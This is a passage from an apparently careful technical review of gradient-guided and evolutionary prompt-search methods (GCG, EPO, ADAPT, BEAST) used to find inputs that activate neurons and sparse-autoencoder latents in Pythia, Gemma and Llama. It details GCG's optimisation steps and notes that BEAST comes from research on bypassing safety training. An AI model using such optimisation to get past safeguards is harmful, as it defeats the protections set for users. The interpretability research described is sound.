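When one flip was not enough, a beam search kept several partly edited texts at each step and computed new gradients for each. A flip that is only the third best on its own can then stay in the search long enough to be combined with a better one. Beam search fooled the classifier more often than always taking the best single flip, particularly when only confident wrong answers counted as successes.

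*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) applies the estimate to whole tokens. Its method searches for one short sequence that causes an error when added to any input, so it averages the gradient over a batch of inputs before ranking the vocabulary.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of search to find out what language models have learned. The program adds a few tokens and a blank to a text, then changes the tokens until the model fills the blank correctly. At each step, it takes the k tokens with the highest estimates for one position, tests each exactly, and keeps the best. This requires k forward passes in addition to the gradient calculation.

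The resulting prompts worked well but made little sense. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the language model RoBERTa was right 85.2% of the time with the prompt "this movie was", and 91.4% of the time with a prompt the search found, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". The text was unreadable because the objective rewarded only correct answers. Searches for a feature's triggers also produce unreadable text unless the objective includes fluency.

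Jones, Dragan and colleagues later tried to improve the estimate in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023). They searched for prompts that led to particular kinds of output, such as French prompts that a model continued in English. A first-order estimate gets less accurate farther from the token where the gradient is computed, so their program puts several random tokens in the position, computes the gradient at each, and ranks the vocabulary by the average estimate.

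In the two-dimensional example, the gradients at P, Q and R are (0, 1), (−4, 1) and (4, 1), which average to (0, 1). Ranking by this average moves Q from first to last, with a score of 0, while P and R tie at 1. Jones and colleagues also found that averaging gave better results than the gradient at the current token in their experiments on GPT-2.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the gradient at the current prompt without averaging. Each round has four steps:

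1. Compute the estimate for every token at every position.
2. Shortlist the k best tokens for each position.
3. Make a batch of new prompts, each with one randomly chosen position changed to a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on the whole batch and keep the prompt with the highest activation.

AutoPrompt improves one position at a time, whereas a GCG batch contains changes at many positions, so each round can use the change that helps most. GCG also draws at random from the shortlist, so the search does not depend on the exact order of the estimates. That order is noisy, as Cardoso and colleagues later confirmed for SAE latents.

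### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

GCG usually produces gibberish. One fix is to subtract a penalty for high cross-entropy from the activation, but the researcher has to choose the size of the penalty in advance, and the best size varies a lot between features. Thompson and colleagues designed Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) to try a range of penalties in a single run.

For a prompt t with activation f(t) and mean cross-entropy H(t), the objective is

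L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ · H(t),

where λ sets how much fluency counts. EPO keeps a population of eight prompts, each with its own value of λ. The values run from 0.1 to 10, and each is about 1.9 times the one before.

Thompson and colleagues also applied EPO to the model's output, and one of those searches shows what λ does. They looked for prompts after which Pythia-12B would predict the word "dog", and rejected any that contained "dog". Here f is the model's raw score for "dog" as the next token minus its raw score for the most likely alternative. The table shows three of the prompts they found, with L_λ calculated for three values of λ and the highest value in each column in bold.

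| Prompt | f | H | L, λ = 0.1 | L, λ = 1 | L, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" | 0.97 | 4.51 | 0.52 | −3.54 | **−44.1** |
| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 5.34 | 2.71 | **−2.10** | −50.1 |
| "canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The" | 4.57 | 8.81 | **3.69** | −4.24 | −83.6 |

Each value of λ selects a different prompt. The three prompts are part of a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts for which the search has found no alternative that is better on both activation and fluency. After the run, the researcher can compare prompts on the frontier and decide how much fluency to give up for higher activation.

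One run of EPO goes as follows, with the settings that Thompson and colleagues used:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of L_λ, including the fluency term, and shortlist the 512 best tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 "children" of each prompt by changing one random position to a random token from its shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 256 children to get their activation and cross-entropy.
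5. For each of the eight values of λ, select the child with the highest L_λ. These eight form the next population.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 300 rounds, with a restart every 30 rounds.

Step 5 selects the best child for each of the eight values of λ from one shared pool, and it can select the same child for more than one value. Thompson and colleagues got much worse results when they required eight different children. Sharing the pool also lets a prompt found under one value of λ replace the prompt held for another.

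At a restart, the program draws a random value of λ between 0.667 and 6, keeps the prompt that scores best under it, and discards the other seven. The frontier immediately gets much worse, since a single prompt cannot be both fluent and highly activating. Within ten rounds, the frontier is typically much better along its whole length than it was before the restart. Restarts help because the population tends to end up with prompts that no further swap improves, and discarding most of them makes the search spread out again from a new starting point.

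GCG is the special case of EPO with one prompt and λ = 0.

A run tests 76,800 prompts, but only a small fraction of the possible single-token swaps for each one. The shortlists allow 12 × 512 = 6,144 different children per prompt, about 1% of all single-token swaps, and the program tests 32 of these, or 0.5%. If only one swap would lead to a strong trigger, and it is on the shortlist, the chance of testing it in a given round is about 1 in 200 for each copy of the prompt. Luck has a large effect on the result, so researchers often run the search several times.

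The results also depend on the search settings. Thompson and colleagues found that shorter shortlists made the search converge faster but produced much less fluent prompts, and they suggested lengthening the shortlists during a run. The range of λ has to suit the scale of the feature's activations. A penalty of a few points matters for a neuron whose activation peaks at 10, but has almost no effect for a latent that peaks at 500. Thompson and colleagues had not tested the settings systematically, so a poor result may be due to the settings rather than the feature.

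The model that measures fluency can be different from the one that contains the feature, as long as both split text into the same tokens. Thompson and colleagues found that prompts were easier to understand when a larger model measured their fluency.

### Words that span two tokens

Both GCG and EPO change one token at a time, so they can get stuck at a local optimum, a prompt that no single swap improves even though much better prompts exist. Thompson and colleagues found that this happens often, especially when an important word consists of two tokens.

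For example, suppose that a feature responds to "umbrella", which the model reads as "umb" and "rella", and that the current prompt has "basket" in that place, as "bas" and "ket". With made-up but plausible values, the four combinations might score as follows:

| Tokens | Activation | Cross-entropy | L, λ = 1 | L, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bas + ket | 2.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 | 1.60 |
| umb + ket | 2.2 | 5.5 | −3.3 | 1.65 |
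| bas + rella | 2.0 | 5.4 | −3.4 | 1.46 |
| umb + rella | 6.0 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 5.58 |

At λ = 1, changing both tokens would raise the score from −2.0 to 1.8. But changing either one alone creates a non-word and lowers the score, so a search that used only this value of λ would stay at "basket".

EPO's range of penalties can help the search get past this point. At λ = 0.1, "umbket" scores slightly higher than "basket", because fluency counts for little and "umb" raises the activation a bit. Once "umbket" is in the population, a single swap turns it into "umbrella". That word is also fluent, so the new prompt can replace the one kept for λ = 1 as well.

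The search can take this route only because half of the word already raises the activation. If "umb" alone left the activation at 2.0, "umbket" would score 1.45 at λ = 0.1, below "basket", and no positive value of λ would make it score higher than "basket". When a feature responds only to several exact tokens together, partial matches don't raise the activation and so can't guide the search. Many rare triggers could be of this kind.

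Testing every pair of swaps in a 12-token prompt would take almost 14 years at the speed of the Pythia-12B search. The prompt has 66 pairs of positions and 2.5 billion possible pairs of tokens for each, or about 165 billion combinations.

Thompson and colleagues suggested letting the search insert and delete tokens, and averaging gradients as Jones and colleagues do. Another approach is to change several tokens in one move. Graham and colleagues have a language model rewrite parts of the prompts periodically during the search. The language model can replace "basket" with "umbrella" directly because it proposes whole words.

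## A Pythia-12B neuron that responds to "exmaple"

The best-documented case of finding a rare trigger by search is in the January 2024 paper that introduced EPO. Thompson and colleagues present EPO as the first successful method for producing fluent triggers for a language model's features. They tried it on neurons, output tokens and random directions in Pythia-12B, and looked most closely at neuron 5 in layer 10 (L10.N5).

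They ran the search on this neuron 60 times, each time from different random prompts. Each run used the settings above: 12-token prompts and 300 rounds, with 8 prompts producing 32 children each. They also used Pythia-12B, the model under study, to measure fluency.

### Phrases, misspellings and combinations

The table shows how some of the resulting prompts end, with the cross-entropy and activation of the whole prompt.

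| Group | End of the prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phrase | "so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| Ordinary phrase | "ex. if" | 3.49 | 6.29 |
| Ordinary phrase | "(so if" | 4.95 | 6.52 |
| Ordinary phrase | "(eg" | 4.95 | 5.93 |
| Ordinary phrase | "(i.e" | 4.95 | 5.37 |
| Ordinary phrase | "ejemplo" (Spanish for "example") | 9.66 | 7.64 |
| Misspelling | "Exsample" | 3.89 | 5.04 |
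| Misspelling | "(For exampl," | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| Combination | "(ie example, if" | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| Combination | "example fo ple," | 6.96 | 8.45 |
| Combination | "for EX'd example" | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| Combination | "example f.ie." | 8.02 | 7.43 |
| Highest activation | "(so for example" | 7.68 | 10.13 |
| Highest activation | "example," | 8.16 | 10.16 |

Thompson and colleagues write that the neuron responds strongly to "exmaple" and to "For exam ple" with a line break in the middle, but they give no activation for either. Of the two misspellings with published activations, "For exampl," reaches 8.06, more than most of the correct phrases, while "Exsample" reaches only 5.04.

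That second value is close to the level at which the neuron's meaning becomes unclear. Many prompts unrelated to examples produce activations of up to 5, and only above that level does the neuron respond mainly to example-related phrases. A label such as "phrases that introduce an example" therefore describes only the top of the neuron's range. Thompson and colleagues did not study what else the neuron responds to at lower activations.

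The rest of the prompt also matters a lot. Two prompts in the table end in "so for example", but the one that begins "Use this to program to a specific frequency" reaches 7.34, while the one that begins "Longlowball in percent apart used number" reaches 10.13. The earlier words must account for most of the 2.8 gap. The two strongest prompts both have strange text followed by an ordinary closing phrase.

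### Does the neuron add up several detectors?

Thompson and colleagues guess from the combinations that the neuron responds to several phrases separately, so a prompt with more than one of them produces a higher activation. On this account, "example f.ie." works because it activates both the circuitry for "example" and the circuitry for "i.e."

The idea fits the way a transformer computes a neuron. Earlier parts of the model each add a vector to the residual stream, and the neuron multiplies the total, h, by its own weights w. Suppose that one part adds the vector c₁ when it detects "example" and another adds c₂ when it detects "i.e." With h₀ for everything else in the stream, the neuron's input is

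w · (h₀ + c₁ + c₂) = w · h₀ + w · c₁ + w · c₂.

If the last two terms are both positive, the two phrases together produce a larger sum than either alone. The sum is only approximate because the model rescales the residual stream before passing it to the neuron.

The published activations are weak evidence for this. "Example f.ie." scores 2.1 more than "i.e", but the two phrases appear in different prompts, and a change of context alone moved "so for example" by 2.8. "Example f.ie." also scores barely more than the fluent "so for example" (7.43 against 7.34). The comparison that would count keeps the opening words fixed and changes only the phrases at the end. It needs four prompts of equal length, with both phrases, with each one alone, and with neutral words in place of both. From their activations a researcher can compute

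D = f(both) − f("example" only) − f("i.e." only) + f(neither).

Suppose the neutral prompt gives 1, "i.e." alone gives 4 and "example" alone gives 5. If the two effects simply add, the prompt with both phrases gives 8 and D is 0. If it gives only 5, D is −3, and "i.e." adds nothing when "example" is already there. If it gives 10, D is 2, and the phrases reinforce each other. The researcher would have to repeat this over many openings, because the opening matters so much.

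Even if D were zero, the contributions might not come from separate parts of the model. To find out, the researcher could run the model on the prompt without "i.e.", record the output of one earlier component, and insert that output while the model processes the full prompt. If the neuron's activation falls, that component carries some of the effect of "i.e." Repeating this for every earlier component, and then for "example", would show whether the two phrases affect the neuron through different components.

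Thompson and colleagues report neither test, but they propose a version of the search that would look for prompts that activate the same feature through different earlier components. Those prompts would be candidates for this kind of experiment.

### Which tokens in a prompt matter

A prompt from the search contains 12 tokens, and usually only some of them drive the activation. To find out which, Thompson and colleagues reuse the search's gradient estimate to pick 32 candidate replacements for each position, then measure the activation with each one in place. They show the largest drop in activation as the colour of the token and the smallest drop as the height of a bar.

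The made-up values below show how to read the two numbers for a prompt with an activation of 7.

| Activation with the 32 replacements | Largest drop | Smallest drop | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 1.2 | 6.6 | 5.8 | The exact token matters |
| 0.4 to 6.8 | 6.6 | 0.2 | The position matters, but another token would do nearly as well |
| 6.6 to 6.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | The token hardly matters |

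In the published examples, a neuron in layer 2 depends on tokens near the end of the prompt, while neurons in layers 12 and 17 also depend on earlier words. This is expected, since later layers have had more chances to bring in information from earlier in the text.

The colour can understate a token's importance for two reasons. First, the method changes one token at a time, so if a prompt contains two phrases and either is nearly enough on its own, replacing one leaves the other in place and both look unimportant. This is the situation that matters for the combinations above. Second, the candidates are tokens that the gradient estimate expects to keep the activation high, and a random word in the same position might lower it more. The paper contains no attribution for L10.N5, which would have been a useful first check on the theory of several detectors.

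### Sixty searches against 500 million tokens

For comparison, Thompson and colleagues scanned 500 million tokens of the Pile and kept the 64 passages that most activated L10.N5. The prompts found by search covered the same range of activation and fluency as these passages and extended well beyond it, to higher activations and less fluent text. At a cross-entropy of 4, close to the average for real text, the best prompts from the search had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than any passage from the scan.

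So the advantage was not confined to gibberish. But the scan covered only roughly 0.13% of the Pile, which has about 380 billion tokens according to *Infini-gram* (2024), a paper on searching very large text collections for exact phrases. The rest may well contain passages that match the searched prompts, so the sample doesn't establish the limits of what the model saw in training.

The result also depended on having 60 runs to choose from. The highest activation in a single run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. A run that peaked at 2.4 never reached the level at which the neuron responds mainly to examples, so a researcher who stopped there could have missed the neuron's main meaning, which a scan would have shown straight away.

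Thompson and colleagues do not report how many of the runs led to "exmaple". If one run in 60 finds a given trigger on average, five runs have an 8% chance of finding it, and 60 runs have a 64% chance. A second set of 60 could plausibly produce a different collection of misspellings. Thompson and colleagues point out one benefit of this variation, which is that runs that get stuck in different places return different kinds of trigger.

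### Neurons that stayed hard to read

L10.N5 is unusually easy to understand. For a less selective view, Thompson and colleagues ran one search on each of six other neurons spread across the model's layers. The table shows the highest activation among prompts with a perplexity below 100 (a cross-entropy below 4.6) and the highest among all prompts, regardless of fluency.

| Neuron | Perplexity below 100 | Any perplexity | Share of the maximum |
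|---|---|---|---|
| L2.N0 | 2.59 | 6.71 | 39% |
| L7.N1 | 0.22 | 3.41 | 6% |
| L12.N2 | 4.95 | 6.78 | 73% |
| L17.N3 | 3.03 | 3.62 | 84% |
| L22.N4 | 2.60 | 5.41 | 48% |
| L27.N5 | 3.02 | 4.59 | 66% |

Requiring fluent prompts lowers the activation of some neurons much more than others. The 6% for L7.N1 depends partly on where the cut-off was set, since a prompt with a perplexity of 112 already reaches 1.98. All of these values come from single runs, so more searching would probably raise them.

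These neurons remained hard to interpret even when prompts activated them strongly. The best fluent prompt for L17.N3 is "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or", and for L12.N2 it is "HELSTON but has not escaped entirely un". Thompson and colleagues do not label any of the six neurons.

Thompson and colleagues looked more closely at neuron 1000 in layer 3, L3.N1000. Search again did better than the scan, whose best passage had an activation of 4.6 and a cross-entropy of 4.3. The attribution method showed that the last few tokens of each prompt contributed most to the activation. Those tokens included words for components, such as "nodal", "modules" and "subsystem", list markers such as "1:" and "2:", and the word "depending". Unlike L10.N5, this neuron responds to unrelated triggers even at its highest activations. Thompson and colleagues conclude that the searches provided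 only a little evidence about its function.

The prompts were easier to make sense of when the target was an output token, as in the "dog" example above. For "grand", one of the searches produced "Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its", with a perplexity of 115. Pythia-12B predicts "grand" next, presumably as the start of "grand opening". A reader can judge whether this prompt makes sense because they already know what "grand" means, whereas a neuron's meaning is what the researcher is trying to find out.

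### Random directions in the residual stream

The paper's largest experiment measures how well the search performs in general. Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in the residual stream at each of seven layers, from layer 4 to layer 28, for 350 in total. They compared three ways of finding prompts whose activations aligned as closely as possible with each direction: 1,024 prompts of random tokens, a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile, and EPO.

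Some directions are much easier to reach than others, so they put the results on a common scale. If the random prompts for a direction have a mean alignment μ and a standard deviation σ, an alignment of a becomes

z = (a − μ) / σ.

With no limit on fluency, EPO reached the highest alignments. When only searched prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 were counted, the scan did slightly better, though the two distributions were broadly similar. The scanned passages had no such limit, on the grounds that real text is realistic by definition. A few of them probably had a cross-entropy above 6, which would have given the scan a small advantage.

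The scan probably also took less compute. It covered all 350 directions at once, whereas running EPO just once for each direction would put about 323 million tokens through the model. On these results, scanning was the better way to find fluent inputs for hundreds of arbitrary directions.

Accepting lower alignment made the searched prompts more natural. For each direction, Thompson and colleagues took all the prompts within three standard deviations of the best one and picked the most fluent. The selected prompts had cross-entropies distributed much like those of real text. They also found that EPO could influence every layer they tested, though less in the middle of the model than near either end.

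To show how far this goes beyond random sampling, the paper estimates that drawing a value 7.5 standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution would take around one trillion draws. The correct figure is about 31 trillion on average, because the chance of a value at least 7.5 standard deviations above the mean is about 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴. One trillion is about right for 7 standard deviations. The correction makes random sampling even less practical, but both figures assume that alignments follow a normal distribution far into the tail. A sample of 1,024 prompts can't confirm that, because it rarely contains anything much beyond three standard deviations.

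Random directions are a fair test of the optimiser, but they are of little use for testing whether either method finds rare triggers. Nobody knows which inputs a random direction should respond to, so there is no particular trigger to look for.

### How rare is "exmaple"?

The claim that search is good at finding rare triggers depends on "exmaple" being rare. Thompson and colleagues write that finding it in text would require scanning a large dataset, but they do not count how often it occurs in the Pile or report whether it occurred in the 500 million tokens they had already scanned.

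People do make this typing error. The list *spell errors*, which collects misspellings by real writers, includes both "exmaple" and "exsample" as misspellings of "example". The list doesn't show how common the error is in the Pile.

It would now be easy to count how often "exmaple" appears in the Pile. The *Infini-gram* index covers the whole Pile and can count any sequence of tokens. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more compact index that includes the 1.3-terabyte training portion of the Pile and counts short strings in under 0.4 seconds. It searches raw text, which suits a misspelling because a tokenizer may split "exmaple" differently after a space or at the start of a line. There appears to be no published count for "exmaple", so its frequency in the Pile remains uncertain.

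A scan of 500 million tokens covers about one part in 760 of the Pile. If "exmaple" occurs 2,300 times in the Pile and those occurrences are spread evenly, such a scan would contain about three of them and have a 95% chance of containing at least one. A scan of 3.1 million tokens, the size of one of the smaller public dashboards, would have the same chance only if "exmaple" occurred about 370,000 times in the Pile. Most small scans could therefore miss "exmaple" even if nearly every large one contains it.

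Even if a scan contains the misspelling, passages with correct spellings could fill the top 64 and exclude it. No activation for "exmaple" has been published, so we can't tell whether this would happen.

Researchers could also have found this trigger without input search. Once a scan has shown that a neuron responds to "example", they can run a list of common misspellings, which would include "exmaple" and "exsample", through the model in a few seconds. Odd combinations such as "example f.ie." make a better case for search than the misspelling does, because a researcher would be unlikely to think of trying them. Researchers could use the same indexes to check whether "example f.ie." is absent from the Pile.

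### What the searches cost

Both methods spend most of their computing time running text through the model, so the number of tokens gives a rough comparison. One EPO run tests 256 prompts of 12 tokens in each of 300 rounds:

256 × 12 × 300 = 921,600 tokens.

The table shows how long the other jobs would take on this basis. The times are based on 200 seconds per run and on the assumption that a scan processes tokens at the same speed.

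| Job | Tokens | Equivalent in single runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One EPO run | 0.92 million | 1 | 200 seconds |
| Small dashboard scan | 3.1 million | 3.4 | 11 minutes |
| 60 EPO runs on one feature | 55 million | 60 | 3.3 hours |
| Scan of 100 million tokens | 100 million | 109 | 6 hours |
| Scan of 500 million tokens | 500 million | 543 | 30 hours |

The large scan takes as much compute as about 540 search runs, or as studying nine features with 60 runs each. Search takes much less compute than the scan for one feature, but far more for a whole layer. Pythia-12B has 20,480 neurons per layer, and a single run on each would take 47 days.

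The token count omits the gradients that search computes for the eight parent prompts in every round, which add roughly a tenth to its compute. Search also needs the entire model to measure fluency, while a scan for a layer-10 neuron can stop after the first 11 of Pythia-12B's 36 layers. That would cut the scan to under a third of the figure in the table, or about 170 runs. A scan can also process long passages efficiently, and if someone has already published one, the next researcher can use it without running it again. The count also excludes the time people spend choosing search settings and reading the results.

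The biggest omission is a comparison of what each method finds with the same amount of compute. The 60 runs on L10.N5 used about 55 million tokens. A scan of that size would have a 95% chance of containing "exmaple" if the word occurs at least once per 18 million tokens, or about 21,000 times in the Pile. If the word is more common than that, a scan could have turned it up using no more tokens than the searches did, though someone would still have had to notice it among all the correctly spelled examples.

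## Searches on sparse-autoencoder latents in GPT-2, Gemma and Llama

Since the Pythia-12B experiments, most published searches have targeted SAE latents. Neuronpedia lists the top corpus passages for many latents, so researchers can check whether a prompt found by search produces a higher activation. In the largest test with a fluency limit, EPO found prompts that produced higher activations than the top passage for about 95% of latents. Searches have found a kind of trigger missing from the top passages in only a few published cases.

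### First attempts on GPT-2 and Gemma

In 2024, a team writing on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, tried EPO on a latent of GPT-2 Small. They chose latent 234 in layer 10 only because the digits of its number are consecutive. In a scan of about 3 million tokens, the passages that activated it most strongly were about legalising or decriminalising something. The first EPO search found a mostly readable prompt that activated the latent more strongly than any of those passages.

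The team then searched for triggers of latents in Gemma 1 2B, an open Google model, and published the results for every latent they had deliberately chosen. Most of the prompts the search found matched what the top passages suggested. An exception was latent 10681, which the team had taken to mean "something is prohibited". Its prompts were mostly about meetings, and the team decided that their first interpretation was wrong. The prompts alone don't prove this, since a search may return only one of several triggers.

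Some of the prompts contained stray tokens. Latent 5373 responds to a token that repeats many times, yet one of its strongest prompts included "shenan", the start of "shenanigans", only once. The team thought the search had probably chosen this token because the latent's direction strongly promotes it as an output. This could happen because they searched for prompts that match the latent's decoder direction, which is what an active latent adds to the reconstruction. A token can score well in such a search without activating the latent, since activation depends on the encoder direction, which can be different.

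Fluency penalties also favoured prompts that began with odd fragments such as "increa", "secon" and "maneu", because Gemma gave these tokens high probabilities at the very start of a text. The team solved this by placing the usual opening of a chat before each prompt.

Each Gemma search tested 768,000 prompts of 20 tokens and took about five minutes. That is 15.4 million tokens for one latent, about five times as many as in the whole GPT-2 scan.

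### A benchmark with a fluency limit

Graham and colleagues selected 205 latents by hand, 102 from Gemma-2-2B and 103 from Llama-3.1-8B. They wanted latents that differ in three ways:

- Activation density, with under 0.1% of tokens counting as low for Gemma and over 0.5% as high.
- Vocabulary diversity, which is low for a latent that responds only to "off" and high for one that responds to joyful text of any kind.
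- Locality, which separates latents that peak on a single token, such as a question mark, from latents that stay active over a whole paragraph, such as one that detects French.

The 0.001% cut-off keeps the rarest latents out of the benchmark, and the published win rates cover only the 102 Gemma latents.

For each latent, Graham and colleagues ran EPO three times, starting from random strings of web text. Each run kept eight prompts of 36 tokens and lasted 150 rounds. They ran GCG the same way but with a single prompt. They also gave GPT-4o the latent's Neuronpedia label and top passages, and asked it to write one or two sentences that would activate the latent strongly. They then compared the text from each method that activated the latent most strongly with the corpus passage that did so, considering only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9.

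| Method | Beat the top passage | 95% interval | Latents with a text in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 96.9% | 92.9% to 100% | 101 |
| EPO | 95.9% | 91.8% to 99.0% | 101 |
| EPO-Assist | 94.9% | 90.0% to 99.0% | 101 |
| GCG | 68.8% | 58.0% to 79.2% | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 9.1% to 26.3% | 75 |

Another table in the same paper reports a 95.1% win rate for EPO. GCG's 68.8% win rate excludes the 22 latents for which it produced no prompt in the range. If those count as losses, its rate falls to about 54%.

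GPT-4o's low score suggests that imitating the top passages seldom produces a stronger trigger. The fluency limits also lowered its score, because only 261 of its 612 texts fell within the range. Many of the others probably fell below the minimum of 3 because GPT-4o's fluent writing was too predictable.

The win rates are more reliable than the average activations. Graham and colleagues divide each activation by the highest value among the latent's corpus passages, so no corpus passage should score above 1. One scores 35.4, so the divisor was too small for at least one latent. This has little effect on the win rates, because both texts in a comparison are divided by the same value, but it can distort averages such as 3.11 for EPO and 2.11 for GCG.

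Searches outperformed the corpus scan by the most on latents with high vocabulary diversity, probably because a latent for a mood or topic can respond to many combinations of words that the scanned passages don't contain. When a latent responds to only one word, the search can improve little besides the surrounding text.

### Two ways to add a second language model

EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting are the two versions of EPO in which another language model rewrites the prompts during the search.

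Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o the current prompts, ranked by activation. GPT-4o paraphrases the best ones and writes new texts to test different ideas about what activates the latent. The program trims or pads these texts to the right length and adds them to the population. GPT-4o receives neither the Neuronpedia label nor any corpus passage at this stage, so it cannot copy a trigger from them.

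EPO-Inpainting is meant to make a prompt more fluent without losing the tokens that activate the latent. It uses LLaDA, a language model that fills gaps in a text using the words on both sides. Every 15 rounds, the program keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations and keeps each remaining token with a probability of 25%. LLaDA then rewrites the rest. In a 36-token prompt, about 16 tokens are kept on average.

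Both additions take little extra time. A 150-round EPO run on Gemma-2-2B lasts about 158 seconds. LLaDA adds about 6 seconds and GPT-4o about 20. The gains are moderate. EPO-Inpainting did better than plain EPO on 60% of latents and worse on 37%, while EPO-Assist did better on 57% and worse on 38%.

### Two labels that needed correcting

Graham and colleagues describe two latents for which prompts found by search pointed to a better label. The top passages for one of them were mostly about recent celebrities. In the EPO-based searches, names of famous people from the past activated it more strongly, so "recent" did not belong in the label. The text sample may have contained few historical names, or none in the context that the latent responds to most.

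Neuronpedia's description of the other latent was misleading. The latent fires mainly on the number "1", as the prompts found by search made clear. GPT-4o wrote texts based on the description, and these activated the latent less. The problem may have been the description rather than the scan. A more careful reader might have noticed the "1" in the same top passages, or tested the description on a few sentences with and without the number.

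Neither trigger is rare in ordinary text. Both cases show that search can correct a label, but only the celebrity latent is an example of search finding a kind of trigger missing from the top passages. The examples are hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often labels are wrong in this way.

### ADAPT

Cardoso and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2026, on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. They used the same three axes but calculated each latent's position from Neuronpedia data. If aᵢ is the latent's activation at token i, its locality on a passage is

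max(aᵢ) / Σ aᵢ,

which they average over the top passages. A latent that reaches 8 on one token and 1 on two others has a locality of 0.8, while one that stays at 2 for ten tokens has a locality of 0.1. Diversity is the number of different tokens at which the top passages peak, divided by the number of passages.

Two numbers measure a search's success. The activation ratio is the activation of the prompt it finds divided by that of the latent's top passage. The activation rank is where the prompt would place among the latent's top 15 passages after duplicates are removed, from 1 (higher than all of them) to 16 (higher than none). The rank is useful when one passage is an outlier. If the top three passages have activations of 60, 41 and 40, a prompt that reaches 45 has a ratio of only 0.75 but a rank of 2.

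The comparison includes BEAST, a method from research on bypassing models' safety training. It builds a prompt from left to right without gradients. At each step it holds 128 unfinished prompts and tries 32 next tokens for each, drawn from the model's predictions. It keeps the 128 results with the highest activation. Because it only adds tokens at the end, it cannot improve earlier ones. For a latent that fires on only one word, it may repeat that word until the prompt is full.

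ADAPT, their own algorithm, starts with a search like this and then edits the results:

1. Run three separate beam searches from a pool of 5,000 single tokens. Unlike BEAST, these can also insert tokens in the middle of a prompt.
2. Keep the best ten prompts, divided into three groups according to the beam search that produced them.
3. In each of 25 rounds, choose at random between GCG's gradient-guided swaps and swaps drawn from the model's predictions.
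4. Reserve two places for each group's best prompts, and give the other places to the prompts that improved most. No group can take more than twice its share of these.

The separate groups prevent one good prompt from filling the whole population with near copies of itself. ADAPT also has a fluency penalty, but it stays weak at first and grows during the run:

λ(t) = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s · (t − t_mid))).

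Here t is the round, t_mid is the round at which the penalty reaches half its maximum, and s sets how suddenly the penalty rises. Because the penalty is low in early rounds, the search can pass through gibberish while it is still looking for the right tokens.

The table compares the methods in pairs, with no limit on fluency. For each pair, it shows which method reached the higher activation more often, and on what share of the 486 latents.

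| Pair | Winner | Share of latents won |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT and BEAST | ADAPT | 84.0% |
| ADAPT and EPO | ADAPT | 78.6% |
| ADAPT and GCG | ADAPT | 70.4% |
| GCG and EPO | GCG | 63.2% |
| GCG and BEAST | GCG | 56.4% |
| BEAST and EPO | BEAST | 50.2% |

GCG was the strongest of the older methods in the early layers, and BEAST was slightly better in the last ones. The two methods tended to fail on different latents, which may be why ADAPT, which combines them, did about equally well across layers.

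### Why searches get stuck

Cardoso and colleagues then examined what limits GCG. To check the gradient estimate, they tried new swaps on prompts from earlier runs. For each prompt, they drew 64 swaps from the gradient's shortlist and 64 from the model's own predictions, then recorded how the estimate ranked the swaps that raised the activation.

Among swaps from the shortlist, higher-ranked ones were only slightly more likely to be improvements, but the largest improvements were concentrated near the top. The estimate also missed good tokens. Many tokens from the model's predictions, particularly punctuation and formatting tokens, raised the activation despite ranking near the bottom, so a search that follows only the gradient would never try them.

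Another experiment tested how much search results depend on the starting prompt. The researchers used 50 latents from the last three layers, including many that had been difficult for GCG, and started three searches from a text written by a language model and three from random tokens. Results varied widely even between searches that started from the same prompt, with a median gap of 20% of the top passage's activation. The model-written start did better in 62% of comparisons. However, the two prompts were chosen because one had the best record in the main benchmark and the other the worst. With only one prompt of each kind, the result doesn't show that fluent starts are better in general.

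Adding a fixed fluency penalty to GCG did not help the search escape from gibberish that it could not improve. The penalty lowered activations across the 50 latents, and larger penalties lowered them more. A fixed penalty therefore hurts when the goal is the highest activation, though the gradual version in ADAPT may avoid much of the loss.

### Strong prompts are easier to understand

A prompt that strongly activates a latent is of little use if nobody can tell what it has in common with the latent's other triggers. Three people, including an author of the paper, therefore rated prompts from GCG, GCG with a fluency penalty, and ADAPT for 60 latents. For each latent, they saw the three prompts in random order, along with the top-activating passages and an explanation written by Cardoso and colleagues. Ratings ranged from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that closely matched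 the passages).

For GCG, ratings rose with activation (correlation 0.645). Prompts that beat the top passage were nearly always understandable, even though the search did not reward fluency. Adding the penalty hardly changed the ratings, while ADAPT's ratings were significantly higher.

The correlation may be somewhat inflated because the raters saw 50 mostly difficult latents plus ten chosen for their high activation. Adding cases from one end of a scale tends to strengthen a correlation.

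The rating scale also gives higher scores to triggers that a corpus scan already finds. A prompt with a clear pattern in a different language or format gets at most 4, and a real trigger that looks unrelated to the passages could get 1. The ratings therefore show that strong prompts often reproduce the known pattern, but they can't measure how well a search finds triggers outside it.

### Why GCG and EPO change places

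GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of latents in the tests by Cardoso and colleagues, but on about 6% in those by Graham and colleagues. Several differences between the experiments probably contributed to this gap.

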